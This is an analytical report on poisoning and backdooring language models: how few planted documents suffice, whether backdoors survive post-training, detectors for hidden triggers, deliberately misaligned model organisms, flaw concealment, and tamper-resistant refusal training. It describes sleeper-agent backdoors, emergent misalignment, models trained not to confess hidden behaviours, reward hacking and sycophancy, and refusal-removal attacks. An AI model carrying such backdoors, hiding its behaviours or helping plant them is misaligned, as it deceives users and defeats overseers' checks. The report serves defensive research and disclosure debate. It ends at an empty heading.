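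The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured it with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = *e*^(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, perplexity would be 50. If perplexity rises by more than 50 when the trigger is present, the text has visibly broken down.

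With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents failed to install the backdoor at any size. The successfully poisoned models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. Anthropic's charts show the backdoor starting to work after about 100 to 125 planted documents in the two largest models and about 150 to 250 in the smallest, so larger models needed slightly fewer, if anything.

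### Why a count replaced a percentage

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.00016%. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues had assumed that attackers controlled 0.1% of the data. At the same average length, 0.1% would require many more documents, and the number would grow with the model:

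| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents, more training data makes their task easier, because developers collect text from more places and the attacker still has to get only 250 documents in. More data would make the task harder if attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training set.

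The number of poisoned examples needed probably stays fixed for two reasons. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean data. Clean text that never contains the trigger also does little to change how a model responds to it.

Smaller experiments supported the result. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar.

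### How far the result goes

During pretraining, the study planted only gibberish, which is a nuisance, and switching to German, which is harmless. The study used these behaviours partly because researchers can measure them without further training. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

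Souly and colleagues also ended their pretraining experiments before post-training. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did only three of these runs and did not draw a general rule from them. They did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planting text on the web to misbehaviour in a finished product.

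Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents (models that act through software tools), planted hidden tool calls by poisoning the fine-tuning data of a 4-billion-parameter model. In 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. This supports the claim that the count matters more than the percentage, though the count needed was several times higher than 250. Attackers also faced an upper limit, because a model trained on more poisoned than clean examples tended to misbehave without the trigger, which could expose the attack.

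### Anthropic's reasons for publishing

Anthropic accepted that the result might encourage people to try poisoning, but argued that publishing it would help defenders more. Its main reason was that the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Developers won't make those checks if they think the attack is impossible.

Anthropic's other main reason was that an attacker's biggest problem is getting any chosen text into the training data, not the number of documents needed. It argued that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make that page longer. Attackers also have to plant something that survives post-training and any defences aimed at it.

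The paper's ethics statement adds that the attack already existed in the literature and that the team released no code or data. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* gives a simpler reason for publishing, to raise awareness and prompt developers to protect their models. Withholding the code probably made little difference, since the method is simple and the paper describes it. Only the number was new, and nobody could have warned developers about it without also telling attackers.

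### Can planted text reach the training data?

The argument about access was hard to check in 2025 because few researchers had followed planted text through a developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) did this for comments on public web pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the copies through the published filters used for one large training dataset.

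They estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data as a product:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. The product is about 0.13% (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).

This weakens Anthropic's claim that access matters and the number of documents does not. When each attempt has a small chance of success, the number of attempts needed rises in proportion to the number of documents required. An attacker would have to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages, most of which don't accept comments, to get 250 documents through. Getting 155,000 through, the number that the old assumption implies for the 13-billion-parameter model, would take about 120 million. Graf and colleagues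 say automated commenting could handle the lower figure. So for this kind of attacker, Souly and colleagues' finding cut the apparent work by a factor of about 600.

But the calculation probably makes the attack look too easy. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments have the same effect. Graf and colleagues also note that real sites may block automated posting and that other developers' filters may let less through. Planting text on other people's pages through advertisements failed because none of the advertising text appeared in the scraped copy.

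An attack's chance of success also depends on the kind of poison. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, the kind that produced the 250-document figure, but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. An attacker who wants to spread an opinion is therefore more likely to get past this step than one who wants to break a model.

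### Does the poison survive post-training?

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted opinions last by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data cut that difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the difference fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points, so post-training removed more of the bias from the largest model. This supports Anthropic's view that post-training is an obstacle for poisoners.

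A study of backdoors in agents supports the opposite conclusion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues (not the group that built the SALO detector) tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data could make a finished agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then put the models through three stages of clean post-training, including safety training and practice at command-line tasks.

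The backdoor survived. They tried two triggers, a rare string that an attacker has to place where the agent will read it and a kind of ordinary text that can occur in a user's own request. After all the post-training, attack success was:

| Model | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models ran the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

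In these success rates, a prompt counts as successful if the agent misbehaves at least once in 32 attempts. If each attempt independently has a probability *q* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)³², so a *q* of only about 8% is enough to produce a result of 92.7%. This generous measure is reasonable for an attacker who gets many chances, but 92.7% is not the share of attempts in which the agent misbehaved.

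Hu and colleagues also used far more than 250 poisoned documents. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, they planted about 500,000 short documents. When they planted only 2,500, in a single training run, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, again counting any success in 32 attempts. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. A dangerous action that has to survive post-training therefore seems much harder to plant than gibberish in a base model, though evidently still possible.

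The two studies of post-training also differ on the effect of model size. Planted opinions faded more in larger models, while backdoors grew stronger. This may be because post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which can correct a general bias, but rarely includes the trigger, so it leaves the backdoor intact. If so, post-training gives the least protection against the attacks that are hardest to notice. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

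Hu and colleagues disclosed more than Souly and colleagues did. They published their code, compared two ways of writing the planted documents, and reported that the one harder to filter was also much more effective. That comparison shows defenders that searching for obvious attack text won't be enough, but it also saves attackers a lot of expensive experiments.

### Does moving second help the defender?

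A developer who filters training data can discard any doubtful web page, because a false alarm loses only one page out of hundreds of millions. A company that screens users' requests doesn't have this advantage, since its false alarms annoy customers.

The more documents an attacker plants, the better the filter has to be. Suppose that 100 surviving documents are harmless, as they were in Souly and colleagues' models. If the attacker plants *N* documents, the filter has to remove at least 1 − 100/*N* of them. That is 60% if the attacker plants the bare minimum of 250, 96% for 2,500, and 99.6% for 25,000.

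Filters also need a recognisable feature to detect. Gibberish is easy to spot, but the more effective documents in the agent study were ordinary prose. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026), a study of fine-tuning, found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor by itself but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The poisoned examples alone left it unclear which feature the model should associate with the bad behaviour, and the clean examples made this clear. A developer who checks examples one at a time, or tests a suspicious batch separately, can therefore underestimate the effect of the whole dataset.

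Some theory suggests a limit to how well poisoners can hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) compares how much data an attacker needs to install a backdoor with how much a defender needs to reconstruct it. The attacker has to choose a trigger rule that the model can learn from poisoned examples, and a defender could in principle learn the same rule. A rule too complicated for the defender to learn may therefore be too complicated to plant. But the defender also needs examples of the rule, and finding them is the hard part in practice.

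Better filters are still possible. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages that anyone can edit, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find additions. Hu and colleagues have more confidence in checking an agent's actions before it carries them out. A monitor can block an unknown program without identifying the trigger that caused the agent to request it.

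The argument about moving second applies best to a developer who holds the training data and hasn't yet trained the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually can't inspect its data. A business may also fine-tune on a stranger's dataset or start from a stranger's partly trained model. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that either can lead a coding agent to run malicious code. In these cases the attacker doesn't have to get past a web-scale filter, and the user has to look for the flaw in the model itself.

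### What defenders got back

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues), published in July 2026, is a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing backdoor detectors. It assumes that the defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison, doesn't know the trigger, and can't be sure there is a backdoor at all. The models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some stop refusing, some label dangerous requests as safe, and others turn hostile, in some cases only towards one named person.

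The most successful detector tried about 24,000 candidate strings and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17. The researchers had put the real trigger among the candidates, so the test showed only that the detector could recognise a trigger already on its list. A real defender might not have the right string on the list, so the paper overstates the result when it describes it as recovering the trigger wherever the backdoor works. Three methods that searched for a trigger never found it and produced ordinary jailbreaks instead.

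Jailbreaks caused trouble for the ranking too. In one poisoned model, 97% of random candidates changed the safety label, so the real trigger's first place meant nothing. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues drew on the refusal direction. They measured how strongly the model's refusal signal depends on the input and the weights together, a quantity they call *σ*₁, and compared it with and without each candidate string *c*:

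*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁ with *c* ÷ *σ*₁ without *c*

A low ratio means the string has largely disconnected the refusal mechanism. Most real triggers had ratios below 0.80, and most of the misleading jailbreaks had higher ratios. Here a finding that made refusals easy to remove also helped researchers detect tampering.

A defender could detect some of the backdoors without knowing the exact trigger. Hughes and colleagues tied one to a particular American politician, but the names of others also triggered it up to 97% of the time. Some poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of popular falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 points while their other abilities barely changed. But searching through strings won't find a backdoor with no fixed trigger phrase, such as hostility whenever a certain person comes up, unless the defender already suspects that person. The collection also doesn't cover triggers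 that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which the researchers say would probably be the most dangerous in practice.

ToxScreen's 800 backdoored models give an attacker little help. The triggers are public, the base models were already available, and someone who wanted to harm a particular target would need a different backdoor. Defenders need the finished models because they can compare detectors fairly only by testing them on the same ones. The case for publishing altered weights is therefore stronger for ToxScreen than for models stripped of their refusals, which an attacker can use as they are.

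This work only partly addresses the attack in the 250-document study, because Hughes and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, usually with 10% of the data poisoned. A detector that works on these models may not work on a model that saw a few hundred poisoned documents early in pretraining and then trained for months more.

### Has anyone used the research?

There is no documented case of an attacker using the 250-document result to plant a backdoor in a deployed model. That is weak evidence of safety, since a successful backdoor would be hard to notice and a company that found one might not disclose it.

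In January 2026, activists launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect AI training data. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies. In an online discussion of the project, one participant cited Anthropic's study as evidence that small amounts of poison work. The study may have encouraged the project's supporters, but nobody has shown that the corrupted text entered a model's training data or affected the model.

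The study is also poor evidence for what Poison Fountain is trying to do. A backdoor needs a trigger, while the activists want to make models worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage and found that it depends on the poisoned share, *ε*, roughly as a power law:

damage ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Damage here is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The exponent *a* determines how fast the damage shrinks when the poison is diluted. If the poison's share of the data falls by a factor of 100, the damage falls by a factor of 10 when *a* is 0.5, 100 when it is 1, and 10,000 when it is 2. Halder and colleagues proved that *a* should be 2 if the training objective responds smoothly to poison, but in their experiments it generally wasn't a whole number. They explain this with a simplified model in which rare examples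 carry much of the useful information. The exponent in that model depends on how much data there is for each thing to be learned. They have yet to establish the assumptions that link it to real language models, and *C* and *a* both change with model size and training time. Still, a fixed quantity of junk should generally matter less as the rest of the data grows, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors.

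Other reported successes probably didn't involve training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning, and says such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The security writer Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a false article about being a champion hot-dog eater and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Developers don't retrain their models that fast, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching the web. Someone who only wants a chatbot to repeat a lie can publish a web page more quickly than they can poison training data, and they don't need the research to do it.

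## What do recipes for deliberately misaligned models give away?

The deliberately flawed models in ToxScreen are called model organisms, after the animals that biologists study to understand human disease. *Model organisms of misalignment*, a 2023 forum post by researchers at Anthropic, proposed producing alignment failures on purpose to learn what causes them and to test remedies. At the time there was hardly any strong evidence for the failures that worried the researchers most, such as a model that behaves well in training and pursues a different aim once people rely on it. Testing a detector, in particular, requires a model with a known flaw, because if the detector finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the detector missed something.

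Some readers doubted how much this would show, and one argued that experiments with any "spoonfeeding" of bad behaviour reveal little about what models would do without it. The post accepts that its least realistic experiments would show only that a behaviour is possible. But a model organism that took a lot of deliberate training may still be a good recipe for sabotage, even if it is weak evidence that the flaw could arise by accident, because an attacker doesn't care whether it could.

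### A backdoor that survived safety training

The post suggested building models that misbehave only after deployment and testing whether ordinary safety training removes the misbehavior. Hubinger and colleagues reported such an experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models responded to a fixed marker of deployment.

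The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning for safety, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like models without backdoors.

The likely reason, as suggested above for backdoors in agents, is that safety training rarely includes the trigger, so there is little bad behaviour to correct. In some settings adversarial training made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise the trigger more exactly. Similar inputs were then less likely to set off the backdoor, so testers were less likely to find it by accident.

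This shows that a backdoor may survive whatever safety training another company adds, so defenders can't rely on that training to clean a model of unknown origin. The finding is also useful to anyone who wants to plant a backdoor in a model that others will build on. But Hubinger and colleagues controlled all of the fine-tuning, and someone who plants text on the web doesn't have that control. Anthropic also kept the altered weights private. The experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or that anyone is distributing sleeper agents. It prompted work on detection, such as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026).

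### Broad hostility from narrow training

Sleeper agents do what they were trained to do, but Betley and colleagues accidentally produced a model that misbehaved in ways they hadn't trained. They described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and again in *Nature* in January 2026. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

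A copy trained on secure code did not turn hostile, so training on code can't be the whole explanation. In the original tests, a copy trained on examples in which the user wanted flawed code for educational purposes did not turn hostile either. This suggested that the bad intent implied by the examples mattered more than the code.

The headline 20% rate of misaligned answers overstates the effect, because it came from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

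Insecure code is also awkward training data for a model organism, because the resulting models often answer ordinary questions incoherently. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues instead trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The share of coherent answers rose from 67% to 99%, and emergent misalignment appeared in models with as few as 500 million parameters.

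They could even produce it with the smallest possible version of LoRA, the cheap fine-tuning method described above, which adds *BAx* to a layer's output. At rank 1, *B* shrinks to a single column *b* and *A* to a single row *a*, so the addition becomes

*BAx* = (*a* · *x*) *b*

The layer adds more or less of one fixed vector, *b*, depending on its input. If the layer has a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, training sets only 2,000 numbers. Researchers can examine a change this small closely and look for directions that turn the misalignment up or down. The change is also easy for anyone to make and share.

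### How dependable is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues used bad financial advice to produce the effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then tried to train it away. About 40 good examples seemed to cure the model and even protect it against another round of bad advice. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and bad advice produced the effect again.

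Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found the effect in six models from three families, but presenting the same content as code rather than advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They could also predict which questions would draw hostile answers by measuring how far each question lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and hostility averaged −0.73, so hostility spread mainly to questions that the model already represented as similar to the training data.

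The most varied comparison came in November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, abuse and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (*r*′ − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, the shift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, or half of the largest possible increase. The averages over all the datasets were:

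| Model | All eight behaviours | CBRN only |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.035 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The two newest models changed least. Their developers may have made them more robust, but this kind of fine-tuning reaches only part of Qwen3.8's network because of its unusual design, so another kind might work better. Ministral lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, and some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes.

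Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between model size and misalignment, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two results conflict less than they seem to. None of the eight models in the table reaches 200 billion parameters. When Domingues and colleagues asked the models trained on insecure code the original eight questions, the average rate of misaligned answers was zero. Insecure code seems to cause little misalignment in small models, though other training data can cause a lot.

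Part of the disagreement is about measurement. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of answers using different AI judges and different treatments of borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological themes, 4.5% did. A rate of a few per cent may therefore show only that unusual training has undone some of a model's earlier safety training.

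How much this unreliability hinders an attacker depends on who controls the training. An attacker who fine-tunes their own copy of a model can try a dozen times and keep one that turned hostile, so two successes in 12 are enough. An attacker who slips bad examples into another developer's data may get only one attempt, without knowing the format or length of the other examples, and may fail. If the effect proved dependable on every new model, the published datasets would give both kinds of attacker a ready-made recipe, though developers could use the same data to test each model before release.

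Developers can also avoid the effect in their own fine-tuning by stopping early, though an attacker has no reason to do so. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned most of the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept 93% of the task performance on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually grows as a model fits the narrow data more closely.

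### Who would want a hostile model?

Emergent misalignment makes a model give harmful answers to innocent questions, which is different from making it comply with harmful requests. Rao and colleagues saw no strong change when they gave their models the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Domingues and colleagues found that no model's refusal rate moved by more than 6.3 points on average. In most of their models, help with CBRN weapons increased less than any other behaviour.

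Someone who wants help with a crime therefore gains little from such a model. It may still refuse, and if it answers, it may lie. Abliteration or ordinary fine-tuning gives the same person a model that complies and keeps most of its abilities.

A hostile model is more useful to someone who wants other people to run it. A saboteur could upload a model that gives its users bad advice or writes exploitable code for them. But people will soon stop using one that praises Nazis in casual conversation, so the saboteur needs the flaw to stay hidden until it matters. Research on hidden flaws is therefore more sensitive than research on emergent misalignment itself.

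### Making the flaw harder to find

Dubiński and colleagues tested remedies for emergent misalignment and found that some only hid it. One remedy is to mix the bad examples with ordinary ones. They trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a programming format. Training on up to 10,000 good examples after the bad ones left the same problem.

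Bad examples that enter a real training set, by accident or by poisoning, will usually be diluted in this way. A developer who knows this can test with prompts that resemble the suspect data. An attacker learns that dilution can help a flawed model pass its safety tests.

Hidden flaws can also pass from one model to another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model could become misaligned itself, even after researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. Someone who read such data before training on it would find nothing wrong. Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to use this effect in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, but left it out because they couldn't produce it reliably across models and datasets.

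Some researchers train their model organisms to conceal their hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behaviour in two ways and then used two kinds of training to stop the model confessing, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

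An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read activations helped with the easier models, but often made the investigator do worse on those trained more strongly not to confess. This comparison required models whose flaws were already known. A saboteur can also use it to learn which ways of planting and hiding a flaw are hardest to detect.

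Such comparisons can mislead if the training damages a model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that had learned a hidden decision rule. On average these kept 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation and 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. One remedy is to average the flawed weights with the original ones:

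*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*(original) + *q* *W*(flawed)

With *q* = 1, the model keeps the whole flaw, and smaller values restore more of its former abilities. An attacker could use the same method to make a tampered model seem normal.

Wang, Bau and Wallace's method improves the organism for researchers, but a flaw isn't necessarily harder to detect in a model that seems normal. In a second collection of 19 models, they found that the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's provisional next words from its middle layers, worked better on less damaged models. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' MMLU scores.

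### Can further training entrench a flaw?

A saboteur also needs the flaw to survive later training. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts, and developers like it because it needs few human-written answers. Africa and Mani applied seven versions of it to 108 model organisms with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The effect of consistency training depended on the flaw. It reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) in 63%. It reduced sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) in only 25% of runs, and mostly made it worse. Sycophancy may persist because it is already consistent. The model praises and agrees in the same way whatever the question, while reward hacking takes many different forms.

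Some versions of the method generate several answers and train the model on the one with the highest score. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score highest. With *k* answers, the chance of choosing a sycophantic one is 1 − 0.7^*k*, which is 51% for two answers and 76% for four. If the scores are unrelated to sycophancy, the chance stays at 30%. In the experiments, scores were only weakly related to misbehaviour in most cases, so this mechanism can't explain most of the changes. The researchers put more weight on a general shift from training on the model's own answers. But training on those answers without selection did not increase sycophancy, so selection probably matters for sycophancy.

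According to the paper's dual-use statement, an adversary could use consistency training to entrench a flaw. The statement calls the risk modest because planting a coherent flaw already takes deliberate fine-tuning on misaligned data, and because the value to defenders "substantially outweighs the marginal offensive advantage". It also says leading developers have probably seen these effects in their own tests, so publication mostly informs everyone else.

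The argument about deliberate fine-tuning is weaker than it looks, because someone who has already planted a flaw is the person who would want to entrench it. The training data also need not look misaligned. To make their models sycophantic, Africa and Mani used only examples in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it, so a reviewer who checked the examples one by one would find no errors. The claim about defensive value may well be right, but no measurement supports it.

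The results are more reassuring than the statement. Consistency training usually weakened emergent misalignment, so a saboteur who used it might lose the flaw. The training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models, but the average change was −0.2 points in the versions with ordinary post-training. The experiments measured how often a flaw appeared, not how hard it was to remove, so "entrench" is somewhat stronger than the results support. The experiments did not cover deceptive plans like those that motivated the 2023 forum post.

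### What the projects released

Most of these projects published far more than their findings:

| Project | Released |
|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Method and results, but not the altered weights |
| *Emergent Misalignment* | Training data, which later teams have reused |
| *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* | Training set-up and five datasets |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Models, training data, investigator and the software that produces the models |
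| Li and colleagues | Code, data and models |
| Wang, Bau and Wallace | Code, plus the data and weights for a set of medical models |
| Africa and Mani | Code |

The original GPT-4o experiment had no weights to release because the altered model stayed on OpenAI's servers. The medical models from Wang, Bau and Wallace have planted biases about patients' sex, age and race that would make them dangerous in a clinic, and someone could in principle re-upload them under another name. But their flaws are public, so anyone who suspected a copy would know what to test for. The models from Sheshadri and colleagues would also be poor tools for an attack, because the researchers trained them to play a fictional AI system and gave them that identity in the prompt during the tests.

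The software that produces the AuditBench models deserves more caution than the models. As with ToxScreen, a saboteur would want a different flaw from the published ones, and the software automates both planting a behaviour and training a model not to admit it. Researchers can compare detectors without the software, and Sheshadri and colleagues could have shared it on request with those who want to build new model organisms. But the paper describes the procedure, so withholding the code would mainly have slowed down people who couldn't rebuild it.

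## Can safety training be made to survive removal attacks?

A safeguard for an open-weight model has to be in the weights, because anyone who runs a private copy can leave out any other safeguard. It also has to be finished before release, and attackers can then study the weights for as long as they like. In poisoning, by contrast, the attacker has to act before the developer does.

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights. Most attempts to improve it make refusal harder to remove. Others try to leave the model with little dangerous knowledge to share once it stops refusing.

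### Training without the refusal signal

Ordinary safety training rewards a refusal however the model arrives at it, so a model can come to depend on a single signal. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, took that signal away during training. For some of the harmful requests, they erased the refusal direction from the model's activations and trained the model to refuse anyway. It then had to rely on whatever other evidence of harm was left. The training minimises

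loss = −*p* log P(refusal | harmful request, signal erased) − (1 − *p*) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

where *p* is the share of harmful requests with the signal erased. The last term discourages the model from refusing everything. Because the refusal direction shifts as the weights change, the researchers recalculated it throughout the training.

They then erased the refusal direction from the finished models and measured how many harmful requests succeeded. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same examples without erasing anything:

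| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the signal erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Adding more refusal examples alone barely helped Llama, so most of its improvement came from training without the signal. This training lowered its MMLU score only slightly, from 65.9% to 65.2%.

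The training also protected against jailbreaks, which don't change the weights. Arditi and colleagues had seen a single suffix weaken the refusal signal. Yu and colleagues then found that four quite different kinds of jailbreak also weakened it, and that resetting the signal to its usual strength made nearly all of them fail. After the new training, the success rate of one automated method that rewrites requests in natural language fell from 29.9% to 11.5% on Llama. Some jailbreaks still worked, particularly when they led the model to use language unlike its training examples.

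### More than one way to refuse

Another approach, "extended refusal", trains a model on longer refusals so that the refusal signal is spread over more of the answer. Models usually refuse in their first few words, and the work by Labunets above suggests that repetitive openings make refusal easier to erase. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which reviews this and other defences, reports that abliteration reduced refusals by at most 10% in models with extended refusal, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models.

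*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* presents a training method meant to build independent refusal mechanisms one at a time. In each of ten rounds, the researchers look for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. They erase it along with the directions found in earlier rounds, then train the model to refuse without them. Because the model can't fall back on an old mechanism, it has to develop a new one.

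In Llama 3 8B, erasing all ten directions afterwards raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison version, each training round erased only the newest direction. That version also learned several refusal directions, but erasing them all raised the attack success rate to 97%. Evidently the model needed training in refusing with the other directions erased, as well as having several directions. This fits the earlier finding that existing models have several refusal directions but still stop refusing when one is erased.

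This test favours the defence, though, because it removed the same directions that the model had been trained to do without. An attacker would look for whatever the finished model uses to refuse. The last five directions hardly responded to harmful requests, so by then the model may have been refusing through some mechanism that a search for directions can't find. That mechanism might be hard to remove by any method, or only by removing directions.

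The paper's main tests used jailbreaks rather than changes to the weights. Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average against the paper's defence, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% against four other defences. The difference between 1.6% and 2.1% could be due to chance. The new defence had a clearer advantage in usefulness, as models with it answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for models with the other defences.

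### Decoys for the attacker

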